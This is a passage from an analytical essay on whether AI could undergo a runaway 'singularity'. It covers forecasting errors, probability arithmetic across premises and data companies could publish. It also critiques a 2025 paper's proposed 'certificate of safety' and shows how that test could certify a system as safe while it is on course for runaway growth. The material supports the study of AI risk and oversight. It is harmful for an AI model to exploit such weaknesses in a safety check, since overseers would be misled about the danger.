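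He also points out that skeptics have a poor forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. This error is a good reason to distrust very low probabilities for new capabilities. It is weaker evidence about runaway growth, since someone can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about whether its growth will keep accelerating.

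Another reply is that a lack of proof that a singularity will happen does not show that one won't happen, so critics who go beyond doubt must support their own claims. Anyone who forecasts that "AI will not run away before 2045" needs evidence about returns, chips and generation times.

Even a low probability can justify action. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a precaution that would reduce a $1 trillion loss by a tenth. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of the loss is more than 1 percent. Williams concludes that collective decisions should give heavy weight to the possibility that the believers are right. That seems correct for cheap precautions that are likely to work. It is less clear for expensive ones, such as a long halt to AI development, which would also delay useful medicines. The size of the probability still matters. Thorstad gives the example of windfall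 clauses, which commit companies to sharing extreme profits from AI and become less urgent as a singularity becomes less likely.

### Multiplying the premises

Suppose each of the six premises has a 70 percent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.7^6, or about 12 percent. An argument can therefore have six likely premises and an unlikely conclusion. A conclusion that needs only two of the premises has a 49 percent chance.

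But these premises are not independent. If AI becomes excellent at choosing research directions, for instance, it will need less human help, waste fewer chips on bad experiments and probably be more useful outside AI research. Suppose there is an even chance that AI acquires this skill. If it does, each premise has a 95 percent chance of being true, and if it does not, each has a 45 percent chance. Every premise still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance of all six is now:

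½ × 0.95^6 + ½ × 0.45^6 = 37 percent

That is three times the probability for independent premises. Dependence can also lower the probability that all the premises hold. For example, rapid progress in software might make chips scarcer by increasing demand for them. If two premises each have a 30 percent chance of failing but never fail together, the chance that both hold is 40 percent, compared with 49 percent if they were independent.

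A better method is to estimate the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones are true. Even then, a critic can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and being slightly too doubtful about each. Advocates can make the reverse mistake by listing several routes to a runaway and treating them as independent. Three routes with a 12 percent chance each give a total of 32 percent if they are independent, but the total could be as low as 12 percent if the same chip shortage would block all three.

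### Measurements that would help

Better data would do more to settle the dispute than better guesses. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish three things above all: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. They think companies could feasibly share these figures. Anthropic may disagree, since it removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's report.

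Data on how much companies spend running AI researchers would be especially useful. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1 percent increase in an input that takes 10 percent of the budget raises research effort by about 0.1 percent. Earlier studies imply that a one-point gain on Epoch's index is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. For each point to raise total research effort by 15 percent, the threshold in the calibration, AI researchers would have to take about half the research budget if a point is worth 30 percent more of them, and all of it if a point is worth 15 percent more. This result is very rough because the earlier studies used different tasks and older models. Still, learning that the actual share was 5 percent or 60 percent would change the argument considerably.

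Generation times would be easier to report. Ord particularly wants them for the two main stages of training, the initial training on huge amounts of data and the later training by trial and error. Falling times would support the case for acceleration, but they could not show where the fall would end. Suppose a generation takes six months and each one is 10 percent shorter than the last. If this continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. If no generation could take less than a month, the reported times would still be the same for more than four years. Companies should therefore also report which steps take up the time and how short each could become.

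The most direct evidence would come from experiments that hold computing power fixed. Whitfill and Wu could not tell whether researchers can replace chips, because they had to rely on past prices and spending. A company could instead randomly assign more researchers to some teams and more chips to others. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI workers in place of extra people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or twice both. If they expected little from either alone but a great deal from both, that would suggest a bottleneck. However, people have been poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work.

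A company could test the feedback loop directly by giving similar teams the same number of chips but different generations of AI. If teams with the newer model improved algorithms much faster, and the gap widened with each generation, the case for a runaway would be far stronger than benchmark trends alone can make it.

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much apparent progress in software comes from better data. They don't expect experiments to settle the question. A test at the largest scale needs as much computing power as training a leading model, so very few organizations could run one. A trial lasting a few months also cannot show whether returns will hold up after a thousandfold improvement.

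### A proposed certificate of safety

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes using measurements like these to judge whether a singularity could occur. AI companies would record electric power, data, memory speed and benchmark results, and use them to estimate the elasticity of improvement, which is the exponent in the power law. An estimate clearly above 1 would be a warning if no physical limit were slowing the system. Without such a warning, a company could certify that there would be no singularity, provided that progress also stayed within limits calculated from power and equipment.

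The underlying mathematics is largely standard, and asking companies to keep such records is sensible. But the test treats a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety. Suppose the estimated elasticity is 1.3, with a standard error of 0.4. The lower end of the 90% confidence interval is 1.3 − 1.645 × 0.4, or about 0.64, so the company can't conclude that the elasticity is above 1. The paper's main rule counts this result toward a certificate, even though the best estimate is above the threshold. Worse data widen the interval, which makes the certificate easier to get.

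Precise estimates would take a lot of data. According to Jafari and colleagues' formula, a company would need about 620 independent measurements to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an elasticity of 1.1, if the noise in the measured growth rates were as large as the variation in capability (both on a logarithmic scale).

Jafari and colleagues also wrongly state that moving the zero point of the capability scale leaves the elasticity unchanged. They set capability to zero on a chosen reference date. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 on that date and grows hyperbolically, reaching infinity after a year. Subtracting 1 makes it start at zero, as they require, but the measured elasticity is then below 1 for the first six months, so a company could receive a certificate during that time despite being on course for a singularity.

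Their scale also has a ceiling. It measures how far a system's error rate is above the lowest possible rate, and a perfect system has a finite score. If the values used for the lowest rates are correct, capability on this scale can never become infinite, however powerful AI becomes.

A fixed supply of electricity limits how much computing a company can do, but better software could get more improvement from each unit of computing. Physical limits alone therefore cannot certify that growth stays finite. The proof assumes that the effect of better software is weak enough, which is the main point in dispute. The company would have to estimate this effect from the range of capability already observed, although the proof requires the assumption to hold at every higher level. Jafari and colleagues do not test the method on real data.

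A safer rule would grant a certificate only when the whole plausible range of the elasticity lies below 1, and something close to this appears elsewhere in the paper. The certificate should also cover only the next few doublings of capability and expire when the company changes how it trains its models.
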